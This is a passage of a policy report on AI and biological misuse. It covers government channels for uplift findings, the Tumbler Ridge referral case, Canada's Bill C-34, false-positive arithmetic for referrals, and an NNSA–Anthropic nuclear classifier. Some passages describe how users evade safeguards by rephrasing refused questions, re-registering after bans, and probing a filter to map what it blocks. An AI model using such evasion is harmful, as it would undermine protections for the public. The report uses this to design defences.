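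In the proposed American system, a developer, government tester or independent researcher who found a worrying capability would report it to a single coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would assess the report and, if it was important enough, send it to a working group of agencies that could act on it, with one agency in charge of each kind of risk. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They also wanted developers to have a plan for responding to dangerous findings and a procedure for receiving reports from outsiders.

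The proposal would fill several of the gaps in the arrangements above. The developer would know whom to tell, and health planners would hear about a finding without having to know it existed and ask for it. One of the paper's two hypothetical cases concerns a freely available biological design tool that becomes much better at a dangerous task. Under the proposal, officials would track the tool's progress and develop countermeasures gradually, before an emergency forced them to.

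The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can usually confirm a flaw by reproducing it, and the maker can then repair it. Confirming uplift may require another trial, and a developer may be unable to remove the ability without making the model worse at legitimate biology. The head start would therefore often be used to prepare society, for example by improving DNA screening, which takes much longer than issuing a software update.

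The proposal also assumes that good evaluation methods exist or will be developed, which is optimistic for biology. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague rules can lead companies to report too much because they fear punishment for leaving something out, and the coordinator may then miss the serious cases. They can also lead companies to stay silent because they aren't sure the law would protect them if they reported.

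No government appears to have adopted the whole system, and the compulsory American reporting it was meant to strengthen ended in January 2025. A few later developments resemble parts of it, though there is no public evidence that the paper inspired them. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a taskforce on national security testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, somewhat like a working group of defenders. It is unclear whether the taskforce is still active. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information with one another about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities.

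The White House's June 2026 order created the closest official parallel, a clearinghouse that the Treasury runs with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Its staff collect and check reports of software flaws and help distribute the fixes. It is roughly the kind of coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, but it handles only flaws in ordinary software, so a developer cannot use it to report that a model gives novices too much help with laboratory work.

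### Britain's two new bodies

In October 2026, Britain announced two new organisations that might seem obvious recipients of such a report. One is part of MI5 and assesses threats, and the other develops technology against disease.

MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre works with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, LBC reported. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico Europe report, adds that the centre will draw on AISI's expertise. MI5 already has two similar bodies, one for terrorism and one for threats from foreign states. Sir Ken McCallum wants the new centre to stop agencies producing conflicting assessments and to help the government decide which AI risks matter most. Ministers will still decide what to do about those risks.

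According to Rediff, the centre will produce "all-source" assessments, which means that its analysts can combine secret intelligence with police information and technical evidence. Uplift findings need this combination. The analysts could consider a developer's estimate alongside what MI5 knows about real suspects, instead of the 500 imaginary ones in the earlier example. They will presumably try to do this, given McCallum's concern about bioweapons.

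The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) places the lab in a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, Dstl and the life sciences sector. Hindustan Times puts the initiative's total at £165 million, which matches the lab's £100 million of public money plus a separate £65 million the government announced for countermeasures against pathogens. The lab will work with the medicines regulator on health emergencies and on rules for AI-designed medicines.

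Hindustan Times describes the lab's second purpose as making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which goes further than the government did. The Cabinet Office wants the lab's research to strengthen resilience to biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI", but testing chatbots for uplift is not among the lab's first tasks and remains AISI's work.

Nothing published formally connects the lab with MI5's centre. The government's announcement of the lab does not mention the centre, and the reports of McCallum's speech do not mention the lab. Neither organisation has a stated duty to receive uplift findings from developers. Findings would most likely reach MI5 through AISI. A developer would let AISI test a model or tell it about a trial, and AISI's staff would then contribute to the centre's assessment. McCallum said that all three British intelligence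 agencies work closely with AISI, so this probably happens already for serious results. But developers cannot learn from the public announcements whom to contact, or whether a report to AISI would also reach MI5.

The arrangement also means that some of the people who could prepare for a finding's consequences may not see it. Press reports name no health or defence body among the centre's partners, although the list may be incomplete. UKHSA and Dstl belong to the lab's initiative, which has no stated role in assessing uplift. For UKHSA to change its plans because of a finding, someone at AISI or MI5 would have to decide that it needed to know and write a version that its planners could read. Officials may do this well through existing committees, but a formal link would take little effort and would help if they don't.

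### Can a lab with company backing be independent?

Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced funding comes from two companies whose products create some of the risk. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, are research partners. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the lab would publish findings that embarrassed its supporters.

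The government's case for involving the companies is that it wants to use the best available AI against disease, and a few companies control access to it. As safeguards, the Cabinet Office cites the lab's independent non-profit status and a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities. It also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would reduce the lab's reliance on any one supporter.

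The companies contribute two-thirds of the total, but they have less influence than that suggests, because their credits can buy only their own services. The public money can pay for scientists, equipment and anything else the lab needs, including other developers' models. Still, after a few years of building tools around one company's model, the lab would find it expensive to switch, and its staff might hesitate to criticise a supplier that could withdraw their access.

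People also move between government and AI developers. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, as Reid notes. Such moves make clear written rules more important, although this one is not evidence of anything improper, and very few people understand both AI and government well. When it announced the lab, the government did not say who would choose the advisory committee, how members from industry would handle conflicts of interest, or what would happen if the lab's scientists found a serious problem in a supporter's model.

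This is a modest problem for work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. Scientists can test a vaccine regardless of who paid for the computing, and the companies gain little from a biased result. It would be much more serious if ministers later asked the lab to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models gave dangerous help. AISI is better placed to do that because the government pays for it. But AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, because under present law any of them could stop giving it early access to their models.

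## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Findings about a model don't identify anyone, but an AI company's staff sometimes come across a user who seems to be planning violence and have to decide whether to make a referral. A referral is a report of the user's conduct to the police or another authority, made on the company's own initiative. Most of the recent public argument about referral concerns a school shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The case shows how referral works and how it can fail to happen, but because the attacker used guns, it doesn't show what biological misuse looks like.

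### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated review at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose messages referred to gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, decided against it and banned the account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI later said nothing had pointed to an imminent attack. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, got round the ban by opening a second account.

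On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. She died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa two weeks later. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, the company said it had changed its referral rules "several months ago" and would report the same account if it found it now, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to get better at spotting banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the company's failure to report the account.

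On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco, making allegations that no court has tested. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province also named Altman as a defendant, and that its claims include negligence and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, reports the province's most important factual allegation, that OpenAI's own reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province says the leaders applied a "higher threshold" than the reviewers had.

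If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and the fault lay in who had the final say. If it is false, they may have missed something, or there may have been little to see. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has given the conversations only to the RCMP and refused the province's request for them.

The province's lawyers claim that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. They may be right, since the police would have had about eight months to act, but a referral only helps if the police then find something they can lawfully do. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that British Columbia is the right place for a case that also involves local policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. The company benefits from spreading the responsibility, but those services would have determined what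 happened after a call.

The case is also easy to misjudge in hindsight. OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people it banned in 2025 for similar messages, or how many of them later hurt anyone. Without those figures, one terrible case cannot show where the threshold for reporting should have been.

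### The rules companies publish

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the company's current procedure. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a date.

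OpenAI has kept the word "imminent", the element it said was missing in June 2025, but its staff now apparently interpret it more loosely. The company doesn't explain how much more loosely, or who decides if reviewers and managers disagree. The second omission matters a good deal given British Columbia's allegation.

The procedure has no separate rule for biology. OpenAI's usage policies forbid weapons development, so the company can close the account of someone who seems to be working on a biological weapon. But the referral rule covers violence in general and mentions no authority other than law enforcement. The outside experts it describes know about behaviour and mental health, which would be more useful for assessing a threat to a school than a laboratory plan.

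Police who receive a referral may want more information than the company sent. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) will disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Without such an emergency, the police would normally need a court order, which requires grounds for suspicion that a few odd questions about biology might not provide.

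In June 2025, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States already allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The privacy terms of Anthropic and Google also allow disclosure for safety reasons. Users can learn from such terms that a referral is possible, but not what would trigger one. In February, Solomon said federal officials intended to ask Google, Meta and Anthropic how they handle such cases.

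### Canada's bill

After the shooting, Canadian ministers threatened to make companies report such users to the police. The bill they introduced on 10 June, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), would instead make companies disclose how they decide whether to tell the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who had argued for this approach, describes the requirement in *Everything All At Once* (2026).

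Bill C-34, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a social media company to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator. The plan would describe "the criteria and processes, if any," that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of content that suggests someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also give the number of notifications, the police forces that received them and the circumstances. The company would publish the plan without the circumstances, or anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. A parallel section covers chatbots, according to *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* in The Epoch Times.

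These disclosures would supply some of the figures missing from the argument about Tumbler Ridge. The wording does not mention a weapon, so it would cover a suspected biological attack too. But because of the words "if any", a company with no referral process could comply by saying it has none. The regulator would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

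Section 51 requires chatbot companies to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This might help an angry or suicidal teenager. But someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to state an intention so openly, and if they did, the interruption would warn them that the company had noticed. The bill forbids social media companies to mention a police report when they tell a user what they have done about flagged content. A chatbot company handling a biological case would need the same discretion.

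The bill is not yet law. MPs debated it in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing party has a majority, so the minister can decide which changes succeed. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate.

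In June officials estimated that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that timetable the regulator would start work around the end of 2028. A review after five years would recommend whether to require companies to notify the police, so this route would probably not create a compulsory duty until the 2030s. The courts may establish a duty sooner, since the lawsuits could help settle whether OpenAI was legally required to report under existing law, which is uncertain according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

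### Why biological cases are harder

A reviewer can usually recognise a threat against a school, even if it is hard to tell whether the person is serious. In biology, the reviewer may not recognise that there is a threat, because the wording of a question reveals little about who is asking, and an attacker has good reason not to explain why they want the answer.

The timing also differs. Someone with a gun may be able to attack the same day, while someone planning a biological attack might spend months learning techniques before posing any immediate danger. Police would have the best chance of stopping them during those months, but a company that waited for an "imminent" risk might report the plot very late, or never. For biological threats, it would make more sense for companies to base the decision to report on how credible the threat is and how much harm it could do, and to treat imminence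 as a reason to report faster.

Safeguards also leave reviewers with less evidence. If a model refuses the first dangerous request, the user may give up, rephrase it or go to another company, so the record may contain only one ambiguous question. A user whose question Fable passes to an older model has done nothing unusual. Several refused requests, followed by attempts to disguise the same question, would be much better evidence.

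The police may not be able to judge this evidence. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia who studies internet policy, told BetaKit that a vast amount of what people type into services such as ChatGPT could suggest some risk, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. He was speaking about chatbots in general. An officer would have even more trouble with a long exchange about cell culture, and might dismiss it or treat a doctoral student as a terrorist.

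The company has an advantage when the user has trusted access, because it has already checked who the person is and where they work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that trusted-access programmes could "piggyback" on the protocols drug companies use for dangerous materials, The Irish Times reports. A reviewer with doubts about a vetted scientist could ask the employer's safety officer whether the work was authorised. That would clear up many innocent cases within a day, but it could also alert a malicious insider or damage a career.

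### An invented example with 100 million users

Even a very accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people, because so few users are planning an attack. As an invented example, suppose an AI company has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning a biological attack. Its filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Human reviewers then remove 99% of the false flags and keep the flags on 8 of the 9 attackers.

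| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | About 100 million | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred after human review | 8 | About 100 | 7% |

About 93% of the people this company reported would be innocent, even with a filter and reviewers that were both better than one could reasonably expect. The police would investigate 12 or 13 innocent people for each real attacker reported, and two attackers would go unnoticed.

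A 7% chance that someone is planning a biological attack is still very high. Most police forces would want to know about such a person, and they can check things that the company can't. Suppose police records show that the person has made an earlier threat, and that such threats are 10 times as common among attackers as among the other people the company refers. The probability that this person is planning an attack then rises from 7% to about 44%. A quiet records check does little harm to an innocent person. If the police instead searched the home of everyone referred, they would search about 100 innocent households to find 8 attackers.

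The result also depends heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. If 1 of the 100 million users were an attacker instead of 10, and the filter and reviewers performed just as well, fewer than 1% of referrals would be right. Threats of ordinary violence are more common, so referrals about guns would probably be right more often than referrals about biology made with equal care.

### Should referral be compulsory?

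The strongest reason to require companies to report users is that reporting may embarrass a company, upset its customers and take up staff time, while the people who suffer if it stays silent are usually strangers. Solomon said after meeting OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". A legal duty would take the final choice away from executives, which is where British Columbia says the process failed. It would also apply to every company, so users could not escape notice by choosing the least careful one, and no company could quietly relax its rules.

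Similar reporting duties already exist for sellers of explosives precursors in the EU, who must report suspicious transactions, and for internet services in Canada, which must report child sexual abuse material. That material is illegal in itself, and a trained reviewer can usually recognise it. A question about how a virus infects cells is harder to judge, because it is legal and would be alarming only if the user intended harm, which the reviewer has to guess.

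In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Geist objected mainly on surveillance grounds, pointing out that a company cannot identify dangerous users without analysing private conversations. Canada's previous online harms bill, which failed to pass, exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. The justice department cited both limits as reasons to think the bill respected constitutional rights. The government included them partly because critics of its 2021 proposals warned that compulsory monitoring and fast reporting would lead companies to report too much lawful speech. Geist saw little difference between a chatbot prompt and an email or a search, and he doubted that Canadians would want Google to monitor emails and report on them.

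The comparison with email is persuasive when someone uses a chatbot as a diary or confidant, but less so when they are getting laboratory help. An email provider only carries the message, while an AI company's product writes the answer and may supply part of what an attacker needs. OpenAI also already scans conversations, so a reporting duty there would make the consequences of an existing intrusion more serious for users rather than create a new one. Zajko similarly said that compulsory sharing with the police would amplify existing privacy concerns.

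Others object to the role it would give companies. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The opinion article in The Epoch Times warned that people would avoid lawful subjects if they feared the police might read their chats. In biology, the people most likely to hold back are students and scientists with good reasons to ask about pathogens. Some would probably switch to unmonitored models, which would leave defenders with less information.

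Penalties could make over-reporting worse. In the invented example, suppose the law fines the company for every attacker it fails to report. Its reviewers become more cautious, removing only 90% of the false flags but keeping all 9 attackers. The police now receive about 1,000 innocent names instead of 100, and fewer than 1% of referrals are right. The 900 extra record checks might be worthwhile to find one more attacker, since a biological attack could kill a great many people. But officers who found nothing in 99 cases out of 100 would soon stop reading the reports carefully, and might then miss the additional attacker.

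A duty to report threats is also hard to separate from a duty to look for them. If a company must report only the threats it notices, it can reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. But a law that required companies to look would make them read private conversations on a large scale, which is what Geist fears. Lawsuits also give companies some reason to monitor less. British Columbia's case relies partly on OpenAI's staff having reviewed the account, and it would have been harder to accuse a company with no reviewers of ignoring a warning.

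For now, requiring companies to disclose their referral rules, as Geist prefers, seems a sensible minimum. He thought OpenAI's high standard for referral "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, but said it should not take a meeting between a minister and executives to find out what a company's rules are. In biology, companies can publish the level of danger that leads to a referral, but should withhold the words or patterns that trigger the filter.

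Referral also addresses only part of the risk. In a policy brief on chatbots, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that regulation should address how companies design their products, because requiring them to monitor and report private conversations raises serious problems. This argument applies strongly to biology, because a model that declines to give dangerous help protects the public without anyone having to work out what the user intended. However, refusals also hinder legitimate scientists.

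### Sending doubtful cases to specialists first

A company that is unsure about a biological case could send it to a small unit of government scientists and investigators before anyone involves the local police. The FBI's conference calls with specialists about threatening letters are a possible model, but an AI company would need specialists willing to review conversations that fall well short of an explicit threat.

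The unit's staff could tell whether a series of questions fitted a student project, whether the user was making progress, and which missing step would matter most. They could do much of this without the user's name, so the company might first send the relevant messages with a general description, such as "a verified account at a university", and identify the person only if the unit found the case credible. Innocent users would lose less privacy than if their names went straight into a police file, although strangers in government would still read their messages.

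In the invented example, suppose the unit clears 90% of the 100 innocent people but mistakenly clears 1 of the 8 attackers. The police would receive 17 names, and 7 of them (41%) would be attackers. If each of the 108 cases took 10 hours, the year's work would come to 1,080 hours, less than one full-time job. The cautious company's approach would produce about 1,000 cases, enough work for six people. Either workload is manageable, so the cost of experts is not a good reason to reject the idea, though a unit that served several companies would need more of them.

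The extra attacker who gets through is a more serious problem. The unit could reduce it by asking the company to watch the account for a while, as a third option besides clearing the case or calling the police. The company might then have to leave the account open, with the dangerous help switched off, instead of banning it at once. Banned users learn that someone has noticed them and, as Tumbler Ridge showed, can come back under another name. But watching someone secretly at the government's request is surveillance, so the unit would need a legal basis and a time limit.

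A biologist can judge whether a plan would work but has no special ability to tell whether a person means to carry it out. Someone with an unworkable plan may still want to kill people, and could use a knife or gun instead. The unit would therefore need investigators as well as scientists, and it should pass on evidence of violent intent even when the plan would not work.

The other risk is delay, so if a user appears ready to hurt someone soon, the company should call the police immediately, whatever the weapon, and inform the unit at the same time. It should send the unit cases where the biology is worrying and the user's intention is unclear, even if nothing suggests an attack soon. The company should not normally report a single odd question if the user has not tried to get round a refusal and there is no other sign of harm.

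No company can set up this arrangement alone. The company needs a responsive contact in each country where it has many users, and a clear legal basis for showing a customer's conversations to people who may work for an intelligence agency. The unit would also have to tell the company's reviewers enough about real plots for them to know which odd questions to investigate further.

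## What can governments tell AI developers, and what stops them?

Police and intelligence agencies' knowledge of real plots would also help AI companies design tests and safeguards, because a company that has never seen a biological plot has to guess what an attacker would ask for. Very little of this knowledge seems to reach AI developers today. There are legal and practical obstacles, and since June 2026 the American government and at least one large developer have also had reasons to distrust each other.

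### What developers don't know

Developers mostly don't know what people who want biological weapons are trying to do, how skilled they are, or where they get stuck. Suppose an attack has two stages, and attackers succeed at the first 50% of the time and at the second 5%, so their overall chance is 2.5%. Perfect help with the first stage could raise that only to 5%, but perfect help with the second could raise it to 50%. A developer that doesn't know which stage is harder may spend its whole testing budget on the first, perhaps because it is easier to test.

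Some of this knowledge is public, such as historians' accounts of Aum Shinrikyo's failures with anthrax. But those accounts describe people who worked without AI, whereas agencies may know about people who are active now. Secret files may also contain less than companies expect, because biological plots are rare and an agency may know that a group is interested in biological weapons without knowing how far it has got.

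Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson argue for sharing in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February 2026 commentary for RAND and TIME. They argue that companies cannot close the security gap alone because they lack the classified intelligence that would show them what states and terrorist groups are doing. Governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and records of suspicious users.

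Hersman and Nelson also think companies focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" who tries to start a pandemic. They want more attention to groups and states, and to more likely attacks that would kill fewer people, such as those using chemical weapons, improvised explosives or biological agents that don't spread from person to person. These weapons involve different technical steps, so a model that gives no useful help with a pandemic virus might still help with a chemical weapon. Someone who asks about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

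The argument for separate tests is strong. It is less clear that companies neglect smaller attacks, since Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical weapons and other companies may run tests they don't publish. Hersman and Nelson suggest that some companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data, but they offer no evidence for this, and commercial competition seems a simpler explanation. There is also good reason to worry most about pandemics. If a pandemic attack were 1,000 times less likely than a chemical one but killed 100,000 times as many people, it would account for 100 times the expected deaths. Companies should therefore probably add tests for smaller attacks without moving much effort away from pandemics.

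### A nuclear precedent

The best public example of a government helping an AI developer in this way concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the tests led to a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

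NNSA staff spent a year probing the models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish someone working on a weapon from someone interested in nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, and the team used it to build the classifier.

Testing the classifier was harder because real conversations would have exposed users' private data to the government, while realistic examples from NNSA's files could have exposed secrets to the company. NNSA therefore supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

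In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 4% of harmless prompts could plausibly flag none in a sample that small. Among real users, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that most flags were wrong.

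When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, it flagged some innocent conversations, including some about Middle East news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid. Anthropic gave no figure for real attempts at misuse.

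This precedent is useful mainly because NNSA improved a safeguard without seeing users' conversations or sharing its own secrets with Anthropic. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But Anthropic did not learn from the project who was seeking nuclear weapons, and it describes no procedure for telling the government about users the classifier flags.

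### Why biology is harder

Anthropic thinks other areas of national security could copy this arrangement. A list of warning signs and a set of artificial prompts would work for biology too, but someone would have to write the list. NNSA has unusual authority over knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas knowledge of biological threats is spread across health agencies, defence laboratories, intelligence agencies and universities, which may disagree about what belongs on the list.

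A biological classifier would also have to handle far more innocent questions. If users had 10,000 conversations a day about nuclear weapons and a million about biology, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 100 wrong flags for the nuclear classifier and 10,000 for the biological one. Failing to flag an attacker could be worse too, because someone with good instructions for a nuclear weapon still needs rare materials that governments guard closely, while many organisms exist in nature.

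Warnings about biological risks are also harder to share than warnings about cyber attacks, which governments and companies already have ways to exchange. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, whereas biological cases are rare and the intelligence about them is highly sensitive. Rarity itself makes a safe warning harder to write. An agency that has seen 500 similar cyber attacks can describe the pattern without revealing much about any one of them, but if it knows of only one biological plot, any useful warning would reveal details of that plot.

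### Classification, clearances and tear lines

To read a classified report, an employee of an AI company needs a security clearance, a reason to see the report and a secure place to read it. Getting a clearance takes a long time. In the United States, Hersman expects that few company staff will be cleared and that all of them will be American citizens, although AI companies also employ foreign scientists. A cleared employee may be unable to tell a foreign colleague why a filter needs to change, or to store the details on the company's ordinary computers.

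Hersman suggests relying on a core of cleared experts and giving other people one-time briefings on the most sensitive subjects. Governments and companies could also lend each other staff, and agencies could lower the classification of reports on a set timetable. These measures would help a company's leaders understand that they had a problem, but most of the engineers who could fix it would still need something they were allowed to read.

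Agencies can meet this need by adding a tear line to a classified report and writing a version below it for readers with lower or no clearance. Here is an invented example about cheating at a vegetable show.

| Version | Who may read it | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared officials | A member of the Northfield gardening club says three other members plan to cheat at Saturday's pumpkin show. They tried to forge an entry label in May but could not copy the organiser's stamp. They now want help from an AI model. |
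| Restricted summary | A few cleared company staff | A small group wants to use AI to forge entry labels. Its earlier attempt failed at the stamp. |
| Text below the tear line | The company's engineers | People may use AI to forge entry labels for vegetable shows. Test whether your model helps with copying a stamp, and look for users who keep asking after a refusal. |

The engineers learn what to test, but not the name of the club, the date or how the agency found out. The reference to the stamp is the most useful and most dangerous part of the text. If only four people know that the stamp was the problem, and one of the cheats reads the warning, the cheats will work out that somebody talked. The agency could hide which feature matters by asking companies to test the serial number and the signature as well as the stamp. This would roughly triple the companies' testing, which may be worth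 it to keep a source safe.

The text below the line also leaves out how strong the evidence is. "May" could refer to a rumour or to ten confirmed cases, and an engineer deciding which problem to work on first needs to know which. Agencies could add a rough level of confidence and an expiry date without revealing much more. Companies would also need a way to ask questions, because an intelligence analyst who has never built a filter won't always know which details the engineers need.

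### Export controls and competition law

Export controls apply to some information as well as to goods. According to Hersman, these and other laws against the spread of weapons prohibit governments and companies from sharing information that could help someone develop sensitive weapons. A company that passes on a controlled finding can face civil penalties and criminal liability, so its lawyers may reasonably advise it to say nothing. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. If an agency warned a developer in California about a biological technique, the developer might need a licence before it could discuss the technical details with its engineers in London or with AISI.

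Hersman proposes a safe harbour for companies that share such information in good faith, though she thinks this may require a new law. Until then, an official body could at least tell companies who may receive sensitive findings and how to handle them, so that each company doesn't have to guess. This would not change what the law forbids.

Competition law is less of a problem when a government briefs one developer than when several developers discuss a warning together, because rivals who pool information can appear to be coordinating their business. Developers could probably tell one another fairly safely that a certain trick gets past a filter. Agreeing to delay their next products or withdraw a feature on the same day would be much riskier.

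Competition law looks like the easiest of the legal barriers to overcome. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break it, and Hersman sees this as a precedent. She suggests that an independent body could combine anonymised data from several companies, so that none would see a rival's information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, and a warning about biological misuse need not mention prices, customers or release dates.

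### Liability and an expiring safe harbour

A government warning can make an AI company easier to sue. If someone later misuses its model, the victims' lawyers will ask what the company did after the warning, much as British Columbia's lawyers ask what OpenAI did after its own review. Companies may also fear that their replies to the government will reach regulators, competitors or the press.

People who want a safe harbour for AI often cite the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that share signs of a cyber attack, or ways to defend against one, with the government and each other. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act exempts them from competition law and shields them from some lawsuits, including those over monitoring their own systems. The information they share is exempt from freedom-of-information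 laws and keeps its trade-secret status, and federal agencies are mostly limited to using it for cybersecurity.

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with improving the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that attacked American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the attack, and information from the case went to 80 other countries. The law firm has clients who benefit from the act, and nobody knows how much the companies would have shared without it. But the act's legal protection probably made the difficult decision to share easier for the companies' lawyers.

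The act does not cover warnings about biology, and it may soon expire. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse briefly again early in 2026, then extended it to the end of September and later to 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate voted in July not to begin debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judges that the Democrats' victory in the November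 elections has made the defence bill's future even more uncertain.

Industry associations say another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws. The first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But it lasted only about six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore their protection, so the associations may still be right. Cybersecurity Dive noted that companies which had stopped sharing might not start again for a short extension. Such uncertainty would probably do more harm to a new channel for biological warnings, because companies would not yet be in the habit of using it.

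If Congress extended the act to biological risk, it would have to make the privacy rules stricter. A typical sign of a cyber attack is the address of a malicious server, which usually reveals little about an ordinary person, whereas a sign of biological misuse will often be something that a user typed. A good law would also protect companies for sharing information. But a company that received a precise warning and did nothing should still have to answer for that in court, so no sensible safe harbour can remove the fear of liability completely.

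### When the list is itself dangerous

If a government gave developers a list of the biological help it most wanted them to block, an attacker who obtained the list would learn what the government thought might work and could look for methods that officials had missed. A leak cannot be undone, and the risk of one grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the list, carelessly, deliberately or by being hacked. The chance of a leak in a year is then about 1% with 10 readers and about 18% with 200 readers at several companies.

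Even if nobody leaks the list, an attacker could learn part of it by sending a model many questions and noting which ones it refuses. A company can limit this by closing accounts that seem to be probing the filter. It can also make the filter broader than the list, so that refusals don't show exactly what the government is worried about, but the model will then refuse more questions from legitimate scientists.

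Another remedy is for officials to keep the list and test the models themselves. The classified hacking test in the White House's June 2026 order works roughly this way. For biology, officials could ask the model the secret questions and tell the developer only which broad areas needed stronger safeguards. The developer could not leak questions it had never seen, but it would have no way to check whether the test was fair.

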